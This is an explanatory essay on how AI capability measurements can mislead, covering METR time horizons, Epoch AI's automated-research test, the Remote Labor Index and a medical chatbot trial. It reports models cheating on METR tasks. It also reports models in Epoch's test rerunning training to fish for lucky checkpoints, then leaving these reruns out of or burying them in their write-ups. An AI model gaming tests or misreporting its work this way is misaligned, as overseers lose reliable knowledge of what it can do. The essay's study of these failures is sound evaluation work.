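Flattery can't help a model pass a test, but the model may still be able to pass without doing the task, for example by finding and copying the expected answers. Training on tests may then increase this behaviour, just as training on votes may increase the use of headings.

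METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) says that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats the model's cheating. R&D World reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

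The model did exactly the same things in every case, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because people made different decisions about which successes to accept as genuine.

### Epoch's test of automated research

In research, a system may also describe its results misleadingly. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, came from a paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access.

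On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the lost time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

Both models had nevertheless reported better results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true average. A company that privately enters many copies of one chatbot on a leaderboard benefits from luck in the same way. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol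 left its own reruns out.

The write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the work those mechanisms were based on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Someone who read only the write-ups would probably have thought both projects had succeeded.

This is close to what critics of judged tests have feared, but the scores were misleading too, even though they came from real training runs and didn't depend on anyone's taste. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' records and asking how many attempts were behind each score. Getting a reliable result here required both an automatic measure and someone suspicious enough to check the records.

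Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. None matched the original, so the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea as well as having one.

### Paid work that people still have to judge

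The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI systems on projects that freelancers had already completed for money. Each system receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good, because no program can decide whether an architect's drawing or an advertising animation is good enough to pay for.

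In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because people judge the projects, newer systems could in principle have become better at fooling them. For that to explain the whole increase, the share of projects wrongly judged successful would have to have risen by 38.8 percentage points.

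Suppose the graders accept all the good work and also, by mistake, a share f of the bad. If a system's true success rate is t, its measured rate is

m = t + f(1 − t)

Even if every success in 2025 was a grading mistake, f, the share of bad work that graders accept, was only 2.5% that year. If f has stayed the same, the true success rate in 2026 is at least (0.413 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025), or about 40%. For grading mistakes to explain the whole improvement, graders would have to accept more than 40% of bad work in 2026, over 16 times the 2025 share.

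Some increase in f is likely. Early systems often failed obviously, by delivering broken files or unfinished work, and the remaining failures are probably subtler. Wen and colleagues' judges also approved more wrong programs after the model's training. But those judges had no correct program to compare with, while these graders have a professional's finished work. Most of the rise is probably real, though graders could still miss a flaw that isn't obvious from either file, such as a mistaken formula in a spreadsheet.

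Epoch AI applied a similar standard to work from its own office. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later test of six models, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none met the standard for an employee, although two led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

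A system that scores 65% is further from a competent employee than the score suggests. If a job has five requirements and a system meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all five only 12% of the time (0.65⁵). This calculation assumes the requirements are independent, which real ones won't be, but it shows why a system can earn most of the marks and still need someone to redo the work.

### Medical knowledge that users couldn't use

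A model can also have the right answer without helping its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or see a GP. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to find help however they normally would. Doctors had settled the right answers beforehand.

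When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. On both questions, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

The chatbots had the medical knowledge, but it didn't reliably reach users in conversation. People left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and when a chatbot mentioned the right condition among several, they didn't always pick it out. The test that the models had done so well on skipped the conversation and gave them a complete and accurate description of the patient. Simulating the patients with another model didn't reveal the problem either.

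This result is awkward for both sides of the argument about judges. The models' medical knowledge was real, so gullibility is a poor explanation for their high scores. But the 94.9% was a very poor measure of what members of the public would get from them. The chatbots were supposed to help a worried person decide what to do, and on average they didn't. The three models are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions might do much better, but the only way to find out is to repeat the trial with people.

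### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, compared with an office job that no model can do to an employee's standard, seems to support this view. But success on the two kinds of task is measured so differently that some of the gap may come from the measurements.

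There is good reason to expect a real gap, because developers can train a model on millions of checkable problems without rewarding appeal. In the model of the verdict, a perfect measure of quality has no noise and a b of zero, so choosing the best of 16 answers raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for the judge who saw quality poorly. A system that can run a checker while it works can also catch and correct its mistakes, which it can't do when writing a letter of condolence.

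The way people report results makes the gap look wider. Published proofs are the successes from an unknown number of attempts, while the *Remote Labor Index* and Epoch's office tasks count failures too. The gap would look narrower if OpenAI published the share of attempted problems it had solved, or if a company published only its ten best animations. Scores for theorems and office work also have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the size of the gap.

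Judges' mistakes can also hide part of the gap, because a grader who misses a subtle error makes open-ended work look better than it is. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train systems specifically to score well on those benchmarks.

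Epoch's research test is the best evidence that much of the gap is in capability. Inventing a training method is open-ended work, but the result is scored numerically, and the models scored poorly once the researchers had removed the effect of luck. A harsh or careless judge can't explain those scores. The rejected code is harder to interpret because, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Giving the model the maintainers' comments and asking for another version would help show why its code was rejected. If the maintainers then accepted its repairs as often as human ones, it would mean that the models had mostly lacked information about what the maintainers wanted. Repairs that still failed after several rounds would suggest that the models lacked the ability.
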